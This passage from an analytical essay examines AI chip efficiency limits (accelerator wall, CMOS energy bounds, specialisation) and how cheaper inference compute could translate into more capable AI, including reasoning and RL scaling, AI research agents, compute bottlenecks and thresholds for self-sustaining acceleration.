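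The gain in arithmetic could be larger on chips with suitable circuits, because a simple multiplier's circuitry grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. But much of a chip's energy goes into work other than arithmetic. Dally puts the energy for fetching and decoding an instruction and its inputs at 30 picojoules, 20 times what a single 16-bit multiply-add needs. A matrix instruction performs so many operations at once that this overhead is less than a fifth of its energy, so a chip without the overhead could save perhaps another 15%.

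In 2024 Dally expected a further tenfold gain in hardware efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement, and a 10- to 100-fold gain from more efficient and specialised models. Nvidia's hardware efficiency had risen 1,250-fold in the previous 12 years, or about 81% a year. At that rate, the tenfold hardware gain would be used up in less than four years. Dally works for Nvidia, which sells these chips, but his hardware estimate is lower than he would get by extrapolating his own chart.

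Part of his optimism rests on an Nvidia test chip that reached 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt. It did so with 4-bit numbers, with half of its inputs zero, and at its lowest voltage. At that voltage, it presumably ran at or near its lowest clock speed, which is less than a tenth of its highest. The Next Platform calls the chip ten times as efficient as Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but that comparison counts the gain from shorter numbers a second time.

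Sparse updates have even less left in a well-connected cluster, where sending weights already takes up little of the training cycle.

### The accelerator wall

Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, argue that specialised chips depend heavily on the transistor improvements they were supposed to replace. They divided each chip's gain into two factors:

gain = gain from better transistors × gain from better use of them

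The estimate of the gain from transistors comes from a model built from the data sheets of 2,613 CPUs and GPUs. The model accounts for a chip's manufacturing process, size, clock speed and power limit. Any gain beyond that estimate is called the "chip specialisation return".

Bitcoin mining shows the difference clearly, because miners compute one fixed function. Custom mining chips became about 600 times as fast per unit of area, with better transistors contributing a factor of roughly 300 and better design only a factor of 2. The first move from CPUs to custom chips had brought an enormous one-time gain. GPUs for computer games followed a similar pattern. Their frame rates became up to 16 times higher, but their specialisation return hardly improved.

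Fuchs and Wentzlaff then projected how much further each field could go, assuming that transistors would stop improving at the 5-nanometre generation:

| Field | Past gain in speed | Further gain in speed | Further gain in energy efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video decoding on custom chips | 64 | 3 to 130 | 1.2 to 14 |
| Game graphics on GPUs | 16 | 1.4 to 2.5 | 1.4 to 1.7 |
| Image networks on FPGAs | 22.5 | 2.1 to 3.4 | 2.7 to 3.5 |
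| Bitcoin mining on custom chips | 600 | 2 to 20 | 1.4 to 5 |

Transistors have improved further since then. *Arch2030* (2016) reported a growing consensus that classical scaling would end within six to nine years, and 3-nanometre chips arrived within that time. However, according to the figures in *Defying Moore*, the move from 5 to 3 nanometres shrinks a circuit by over a third but leaves its power unchanged and lowers the cost per transistor by only 4%.

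AI chips have also done better than the projection for image networks might suggest. From the V100 to the B200, Nvidia's peak speed rose 160-fold in seven years. Shorter numbers, sparsity and the second die account for a factor of about 16, which leaves a factor of 10. The projection concerned FPGAs, so this doesn't refute it directly, but it shows one way around such a limit. AI developers keep changing the network and its number format to suit the chip, which Bitcoin miners can't do because their function is fixed. Fuchs and Wentzlaff acknowledged in a post for SIGARCH, a society of computer architects, that returns from specialisation in deep learning were still improving, but they expected them to level off as the field matures.

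*Defying Moore* makes a more optimistic case. Its proposed design, Galileo, would use 12-nanometre transistors and still outperform the A100 and H100, which use newer ones. If that is right, the architecture of today's GPUs could be improved a good deal. But the evidence comes from modelling and simulation, and a better architecture would again provide a one-time gain.

*Sustainable Hardware Specialization* (2024) argues that specialisation can keep raising performance because modern chips can't run all their transistors at once without overheating. A designer can fill the spare area with separate accelerators and switch on only the one a program needs. This helps an AI chip less than a phone, because a phone does many different jobs while an AI chip uses the same matrix units most of the time.

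### The energy limit of present transistors

CMOS is the transistor technology in practically all digital chips. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how many 4-bit operations such a chip could ever perform per joule. They added the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

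Q is the heat from one transistor switching and N is the number of switches per operation, which they also use as the number of wires. C is the wire's capacitance per metre, L its average length and V the voltage. Their ranges are wide:

| Quantity | Range in the limit |
|---|---|
| Heat per switch (Q) | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| Switches or wires per operation (N) | 30 to 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance (C) | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre |
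| Average wire length (L) | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| Voltage (V) | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The middle of each range, on a logarithmic scale, is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation for switching and about the same for the wires. Together that is about 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation, or roughly 10¹⁶ operations per joule. Sampling from the full ranges gave a lower central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, because a high value for either part raises the total energy.

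The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. Ho and colleagues assume that a 16-bit operation needs 16 times the energy of a 4-bit one, and on that assumption the limit is about 207 times the H100's efficiency. One standard deviation either way gives a range of about 40 to 1,000 times. If efficiency keeps doubling every three years, as in Epoch AI's 2023 data, chips would reach the central estimate in 23 years, with a range of roughly 16 to 30. The physical limit on arithmetic efficiency is therefore unlikely to stop progress in the next decade.

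Memory may become a problem much sooner. The estimate mainly covers the wires inside an arithmetic unit, and Ho and colleagues put the energy needed to read one bit from external memory at about 5 picojoules. Fetching a 4-bit weight would therefore take 20 picojoules, while the two operations that use it would take about 0.0004 picojoules at the limit. For a single user, almost all the energy would go into fetching weights, however efficient the multipliers became.

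Electricity also limits how cheap computing can get. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and five years of electricity at full power cost about $3,000. If the chip were free, computing would be 11 times cheaper, and only better efficiency or cheaper power could lower the cost further.

### Stacked, analogue and optical chips

Chip makers can stack layers of circuits to bring memory closer to the arithmetic units. *A Construction Kit for Efficient Low Power Neural Network Accelerator Designs* (2021) describes an accelerator with eight stacked dies and 96 MB of memory. By Ho and colleagues' figures, sending a bit across a chip takes about 0.6 picojoules, an eighth of the energy needed to read it from external memory. Stacking could save much of that difference. It would save less on arithmetic, where removing the wires altogether would only halve the energy at the middle of the ranges. The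 inner layers are also harder to cool.

The limit doesn't apply to designs that break its assumptions. An analogue in-memory chip stores each weight as an electrical conductance and multiplies by it in place, so it doesn't have to fetch the weight. Applying a voltage produces a current proportional to the voltage times the conductance, and the currents add up on a shared wire. Electrical noise limits the precision, and converting the results back to digital numbers takes energy. Optical links send data as light and avoid charging long wires. Reversible circuits would recover most of the energy that ordinary transistors release as heat, but Ho and colleagues say these circuits would require a substantial redesign.

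These possibilities make 207 a poor estimate of the limit for computing in general, but they don't show that a replacement will arrive soon. *Intelligent Computing* (2022) estimates that a new transistor typically takes about ten years to go from laboratory prototype to general manufacturing. Stacking has an advantage here because it can use ordinary transistors.

### The hardware lottery

In a 2020 essay, the computer scientist Sara Hooker used the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. Specialised chips can make this more likely. A network that multiplies large dense matrices runs well on a TPU or GPU, while one with scattered zeros or ternary weights may look slow only because no chip suits it.

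Slow compilation adds to the problem. Golden and colleagues found that compiling a program for some newer accelerators took up to 5,000 times as long as for a GPU. A researcher who wants to test many unusual designs will probably choose the GPU, and may drop the designs that run badly on it.

Buyers face a related risk, because a chip that takes a year and a half to design and then runs for five years has to suit networks that appear more than six years after the project began. The TPU's basic design still worked when networks moved from perceptrons and LSTMs to transformers, because transformers also rely on matrix multiplication, but a chip with one model hard-wired into it can't be reused in this way.

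According to Fuchs and Wentzlaff, a specialised chip is a safer investment when algorithms are stable, but there is then less to gain from further specialisation. When algorithms are still changing, there is more to gain, but new ones can make the chip obsolete. General matrix units are a reasonable compromise. Merritt reports Dally's claim that complex instructions make GPUs as efficient as dedicated accelerators while keeping them programmable.

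### Can AI shorten chip design?

Faster chip design could raise the rate of growth as well as bring a one-time gain. If a generation takes 18 months and performance per dollar grows 49% a year, each generation multiplies performance per dollar by about 1.8. Delivering the same improvement every 12 months would raise growth to about 80% a year. This assumes that engineers have enough new ideas for each generation and that factories can keep up.

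The best-known evidence concerns floorplanning, the placement of large blocks on a chip. In 2021 Google researchers reported in Nature that a reinforcement-learning program had produced a floorplan in under six hours, a task that could take engineers months. They said the results were as good as or better than the engineers', and that Google had used the method for a TPU. Other researchers have disputed how the method compares with existing software. The result also covers only one step of chip design and doesn't show that the whole project finished sooner.

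*Defying Moore* gives about 18 months as the typical time from a detailed circuit description to a working chip. If floorplanning took three of those months and held up all other work, cutting it to a few hours would shorten the project to about 15 months. Engineers would still have to check the design, manufacture the chip and test it. Google took 15 months to produce the first TPU without a fast floorplanning tool, and Jouppi and colleagues include the invention of the architecture and compiler in that time. The chip's simplicity and limited purpose probably saved more time than faster floorplanning would have.

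## How does more inference compute become more capable AI?

Faster chips lead to more capable AI only if someone uses the saved compute for more work, such as longer reasoning, further training or research on the next model. With the same model, prompt and number of tokens, an answer is as likely to be right after a second as after a minute. An operator who passes the saving on as lower prices makes an existing ability cheaper but doesn't improve the best attainable result.

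### Longer reasoning on one problem

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and more working often lets them solve problems they would otherwise get wrong. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes a chart that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. Using 100 times as much inference compute raised o1's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 20% to about 80%, or roughly nine points per doubling. If inference became four times cheaper and a user spent the whole saving on longer reasoning, the same trend would add about 18 points at no extra cost.

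Newer models also reach a given score with fewer tokens. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December, but each token cost more, so the total cost of reaching the same score fell only about threefold.

Longer reasoning improves a model's best result only up to a point. Some tasks are beyond a model however long it reasons, until further training teaches it to use the extra tokens.

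### More attempts in reinforcement learning

Most of the time in reinforcement learning is spent generating the model's attempts at tasks, so cheaper inference lets a developer train the model on more attempts for the same money, which makes it better. The developer pays for this improvement once, whereas a user pays for longer reasoning at every use.

The returns on scaling up reinforcement learning look poor. On the o1 chart, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%. Ord (2025), in *How well does RL scale?*, estimates that matching the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chart for o3, the next model, is roughly consistent with this: a 10,000-fold increase raised the score from 26% to 88%. At that rate, four times as many attempts would add about nine points, half as much as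 reasoning four times as long.

Epoch AI considers this evidence thin. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis, and the slopes were estimated from only a few data points. The gain from added compute also depends on the algorithm. In one study at a much smaller scale, a newer method improved more than twice as fast with added compute as GRPO did.

### More copies of an AI researcher

Once a model can do useful research, an operator can use more inference compute to run more copies of it, which adds labour. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an October 2026 estimate by Li that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open ones. The number of agents is a poor measure of what they could achieve. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could already run tens of millions of "digital workers", but only on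 a narrow set of tasks.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence on how useful such agents are in AI research. By Anthropic's own assessment, its Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers in 64% of comparisons in April 2026, up from 50% for its 2025 models. Recent models also generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, though they still fail most complex debugging tasks.

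OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. The growth shows that OpenAI finds its coding agents worth running, but the share may still be small.

Running more copies of a model can improve the best result when a program can check each attempt with little compute, as when agents try to make a piece of code faster. Cunningham and colleagues warn that such work may soon reach diminishing returns. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed, however many agents work on it.

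### Faster single agents

Running extra copies of a model doesn't speed up a task in which each step depends on the one before. An agent that has to write a million tokens in sequence would take almost eight hours at 35 tokens a second, the minimum speed that Emberson and Sevilla assume users find acceptable. It would take about five minutes at the 3,431 tokens a second that Groq 3 reached with a much smaller model.

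The leading services are nearer the slow end, at about 30 to 60 tokens a second in Emberson and Sevilla's spot checks in May 2026. Operators could offer higher speeds by serving fewer users at once, but each token would then cost more. Faster memory alone wouldn't remove the limit, because every decoding step also carries a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds, according to Emberson and Sevilla's fit to test runs on Nvidia GPUs. That delay would hold an agent to 200 steps a second even if reading the weights took no time. Speculative decoding helps by producing several tokens per step.

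Serial speed matters less if the agent spends much of its time waiting for something else. If the million tokens came with eight hours of experiments, Groq's speed would cut the total from about 16 hours to 8. The project would be only twice as fast, even though the writing alone would be 98 times as fast. A faster agent can get a better result if time is short or if it can use the hours it saves to try again. Otherwise, it reaches the same result sooner.

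### More experiments

AI developers use most of their research compute to test ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. More experiments can improve the next model, so extra compute for experiments does raise the best attainable result, after a delay.

Inference hardware helps AI research mostly indirectly. Many experiments are training runs, which a chip with one model wired into it can't perform, but such a chip could take over serving customers and free GPUs for research. Reinforcement learning experiments benefit directly because they consist largely of inference.

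### Revenue that pays for more chips

Cheaper inference can also raise a company's profit on each token, or let it sell more tokens from the same chips, and the company can spend the extra money on more compute. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and that its compute spending was due to double from about $3 billion that quarter to $6 billion in the next. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

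AI companies' spending on chips still depends only loosely on their revenue because, as Cunningham and colleagues note, they finance their budgets largely from outside investment. Revenue matters partly because it persuades investors to invest more.

Funding may also become harder to raise. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies' capital expenditure will be $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. OpenAI's compute has recently grown about fourfold a year. If performance per dollar keeps rising 49% a year, sustaining that growth requires spending 2.7 times as much money each year. One company can sustain it for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips, but the whole industry could sustain it only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

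### What is a fourfold gain worth?

Forecasters often combine hardware and software into "effective compute", the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If computing grows 2.5 times a year and algorithmic efficiency 3 times, effective compute grows 7.5 times a year. A one-time fourfold gain is then worth

log 4 ÷ log 7.5 = 0.69 years, or about eight months.

The faster effective compute grows, the less time the gain is worth:

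| Growth in computing per year | Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Value of a fourfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | none | 2.5 times | 18 months |
| 2.5 times | 1.3 times | 3.3 times | 14 months |
| 2.5 times | 3 times | 7.5 times | 8 months |
| 4 times | 3 times | 12 times | 7 months |
| 2.5 times | 10 times | 25 times | 5 months |

The eight-month figure holds only if savings on inference can replace any other kind of compute. If only half of a developer's compute goes to inference, making that half four times as efficient makes the whole compute budget go 1.6 times as far, by Amdahl's law, which is worth less than three months. If inference takes a quarter of the compute, the gain is little more than one month.

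The gain must also come on top of the usual trend. The 2.5-fold growth already includes ordinary chip improvements, so a new chip generation that only continues the trend doesn't make more capable AI arrive sooner.

The algorithmic growth rate is the least certain number in the table. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of 3, 3.5 and 10 times a year, which cover different parts of the training process. The lowest rate in the table, 1.3 times, comes from *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), whose author claims no expertise in training language models. That rate covers only improvements to the core learning algorithm since the transformer, not better data.

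According to the same essay, an analyst could mistakenly count the saving from a shorter number format twice, as both better hardware and a better algorithm. Training a model to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, now costs 600 times less, which the essay roughly breaks down into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from tuning for particular machines and 8 from better data. Measured by logarithms, hardware accounts for a little over a quarter of the fall.

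### How forecasts have treated hardware

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, forecast when developers could afford to train a transformative AI system. Her "biological anchors" model estimated the compute required from quantities such as the computation in a human brain. She assumed that compute per dollar would double roughly every two and a half years (32% annual growth).

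That assumption has held up fairly well. Epoch AI puts the historical growth in computing per dollar at about 30% a year, and its more recent estimate is 49%. Over six years, the assumed 32% a year multiplies computing per dollar by about 5, and 49% by about 11. The model was further off on algorithmic efficiency, which it assumed would double every two to three years. The estimate of threefold growth a year implies a doubling every seven or eight months.

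Newer models of AI progress give hardware more than one role. The model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, treats the compute used to train AI systems, run experiments and operate AI researchers separately. In Epoch AI's GATE model, published in 2025, investment in chips can respond to the economic value of the work that AI automates. A better inference chip would speed up research in the first model, and could also attract more investment in the second.

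Forecasters don't generally expect a sudden jump. In a 2025 survey by the research organisation METR, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, the experts' median estimate was a 20% chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, gave 8%.

### Does compute limit AI-driven research?

AI progress could accelerate much more if AI systems could improve AI software without needing more chips. Davidson argues in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) that this might happen once AI can do all the research. Better algorithms would make the AI researchers more capable or more numerous, so they would find further improvements faster.

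The main objection is that researchers need compute to test their ideas. Davidson's essay, also published by the research group Forethought, quotes Epoch AI's version of the argument. If experiments and ideas are complements, so that each is of little use without the other, software progress can accelerate only until a lack of compute holds it back.

Economists describe this with an elasticity of substitution, σ, which is above 1 if one input can readily replace the other and below 1 if they are complements. A common formula is

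research effort = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

K is the compute for experiments, L is labour and γ is the weight of compute. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the labour term shrinks to zero as labour grows. With equal weights and both inputs starting at 1, unlimited labour could raise research effort only this far:

| Elasticity (σ) | Largest possible increase in research effort |
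|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 1 or more | no limit |

*Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* describes general agreement that ρ is negative, which means the elasticity is below 1. The disagreement is largely about how far below. The table shows that a modest difference in elasticity can determine whether the acceleration is brief or very large.

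Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee. In a simple model this gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would make the two good substitutes and an intelligence explosion at least possible.

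The other model assumes that useful experiments have to be close in size to the largest current models, so each experiment becomes more expensive as models grow, even while chips get cheaper. This model gives an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

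Neither number is very reliable. The study has 27 observations, one for each company and year, and no direct data on research compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always one third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments and puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, so the model's close fit is partly a result of the assumption. The ratio is also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute.

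The strongest argument for Davidson's view is that more thought can replace some experiments. Researchers can choose better tests, learn more from small ones and stop bad ones early. More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute needed for an experiment of a given quality. Critics reply that frontier models benefit from the same algorithms, so a frontier-sized experiment still takes the same fraction of a company's compute. Which view is right depends mainly on whether small experiments predict what happens in large models.

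### A threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues approach the question by asking how much each improvement in AI helps to produce the next one. Progress accelerates without extra chips or people if

return on research × research gain per unit of capability × capability gain from better algorithms > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They put the return on research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. The last factor is about 6.5, the number of index points gained when effective compute rises by a factor of e (about 2.7). The middle factor must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, so each extra index point would have to make research about 15% more productive.

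The available evidence suggests a smaller productivity gain per index point. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, after a period in which the company's models gained 16 index points. That is about 9% per point, compounded, but Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is too high. The twofold gain at the upper end of METR's survey of technical workers would give only about 4% per point.

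The threshold depends heavily on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. If that rate were tenfold a year and growth in research inputs were unchanged, the return on research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, which is below the 9% estimate but still above the 4% one. Averages over 16 points may also hide a recent rise, since each new model seems to help researchers more than the last. Cunningham and colleagues therefore don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

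Some algorithmic improvements work only in large models, so a developer with a fixed amount of training compute could eventually stop benefiting from better algorithms. In an extreme example from the paper, capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. With training compute at 10, raising efficiency from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 20 adds nothing.

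The framework also gives a rough estimate of how much research effort cheaper inference adds. If a company divides its research budget sensibly, a 1% increase in one input raises research effort by 1% multiplied by that input's share of spending. Running four times as many AI researchers would therefore raise effort by only 15% if inference takes 10% of the budget, but would double it if inference takes 50%. Companies don't publish this share, and Cunningham and colleagues believe it is still low.

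### Demand for tokens is outgrowing supply

Developers have to divide their chips between research and customers. Emberson and Sevilla estimate that demand grows tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, which would widen the gap almost threefold a year. A one-time fourfold gain in inference would offset about 15 months of that widening.

The figures don't show a general shortage of tokens. Google says it processes 1.2 billion tokens a second, and an outside estimate for all providers is about 5 billion, including prompts. The world's GB200 and GB300 chips could handle this load if prompts were short, but with long prompts they could generate only 500 million tokens a second. If all software engineers who use AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple do, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second.

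Rising prices and rationing also suggest that compute is scarce. Epoch AI reports that by May 2026 the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30% since the start of the year. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that Anthropic made subscribers' usage limits run out faster at peak hours. OpenAI began to close Sora, its video service, while the number of developers using its coding assistant each week rose to four million.

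In *Ways to think about token pricing*, Evans expects the shortage to pass. He attributes it to sudden demand from one use, software development, and notes that a trillion dollars or more of data centres are on the way. Demand could slow once most programmers use AI heavily, but the shortage would last longer if agents became equally useful in other office work. Emberson and Sevilla's comparison also holds model size fixed, but smaller models increasingly do work that used to need large ones.

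While chips are scarce, some of the compute saved by better inference will probably go to customers who are already waiting for it. This makes existing AI capabilities more widely available, but helps research only through the revenue it brings in.

### Do inference costs slow progress?

Ord argues that progress towards advanced AI will slow as it comes to depend on longer reasoning. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, he credits longer reasoning with most recent gains. A developer can spread the cost of training over millions of users, but somebody has to pay for long reasoning each time a model does it. Ord also expects reinforcement learning to run out of easy gains, because developers started with very little of it and can't keep increasing it 10,000-fold.

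Epoch AI agrees that a new ability can be expensive at first, but very roughly estimates that the price of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. A task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $5,000 to $10,000 a year later and $500 to $2,000 after two years. At that rate, a fourfold improvement in chips would make a given price available 7 to 10 months earlier. Epoch AI adds that the decline may slow, since very small models may never make good agents and benchmarks tend to overstate their abilities.

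Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes Ord's reading of the past. It found that successive frontier models had not become more expensive relative to human labour on the longest METR tasks each could complete half the time. Even with spending capped at one thirty-second of the human cost, the length of tasks that models could complete half the time doubled about every three months. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* explains that a longer task naturally takes more tokens, just as it takes a person more hours, so a model that does eight hours' work for eight times the price of one hour's work hasn't become less economical.

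This is good evidence that rising inference costs have not driven the recent gains on those tasks. Ord's forecast could still come true if reinforcement learning stops producing improvements at low cost, because developers would then rely more on paying for extra reasoning.
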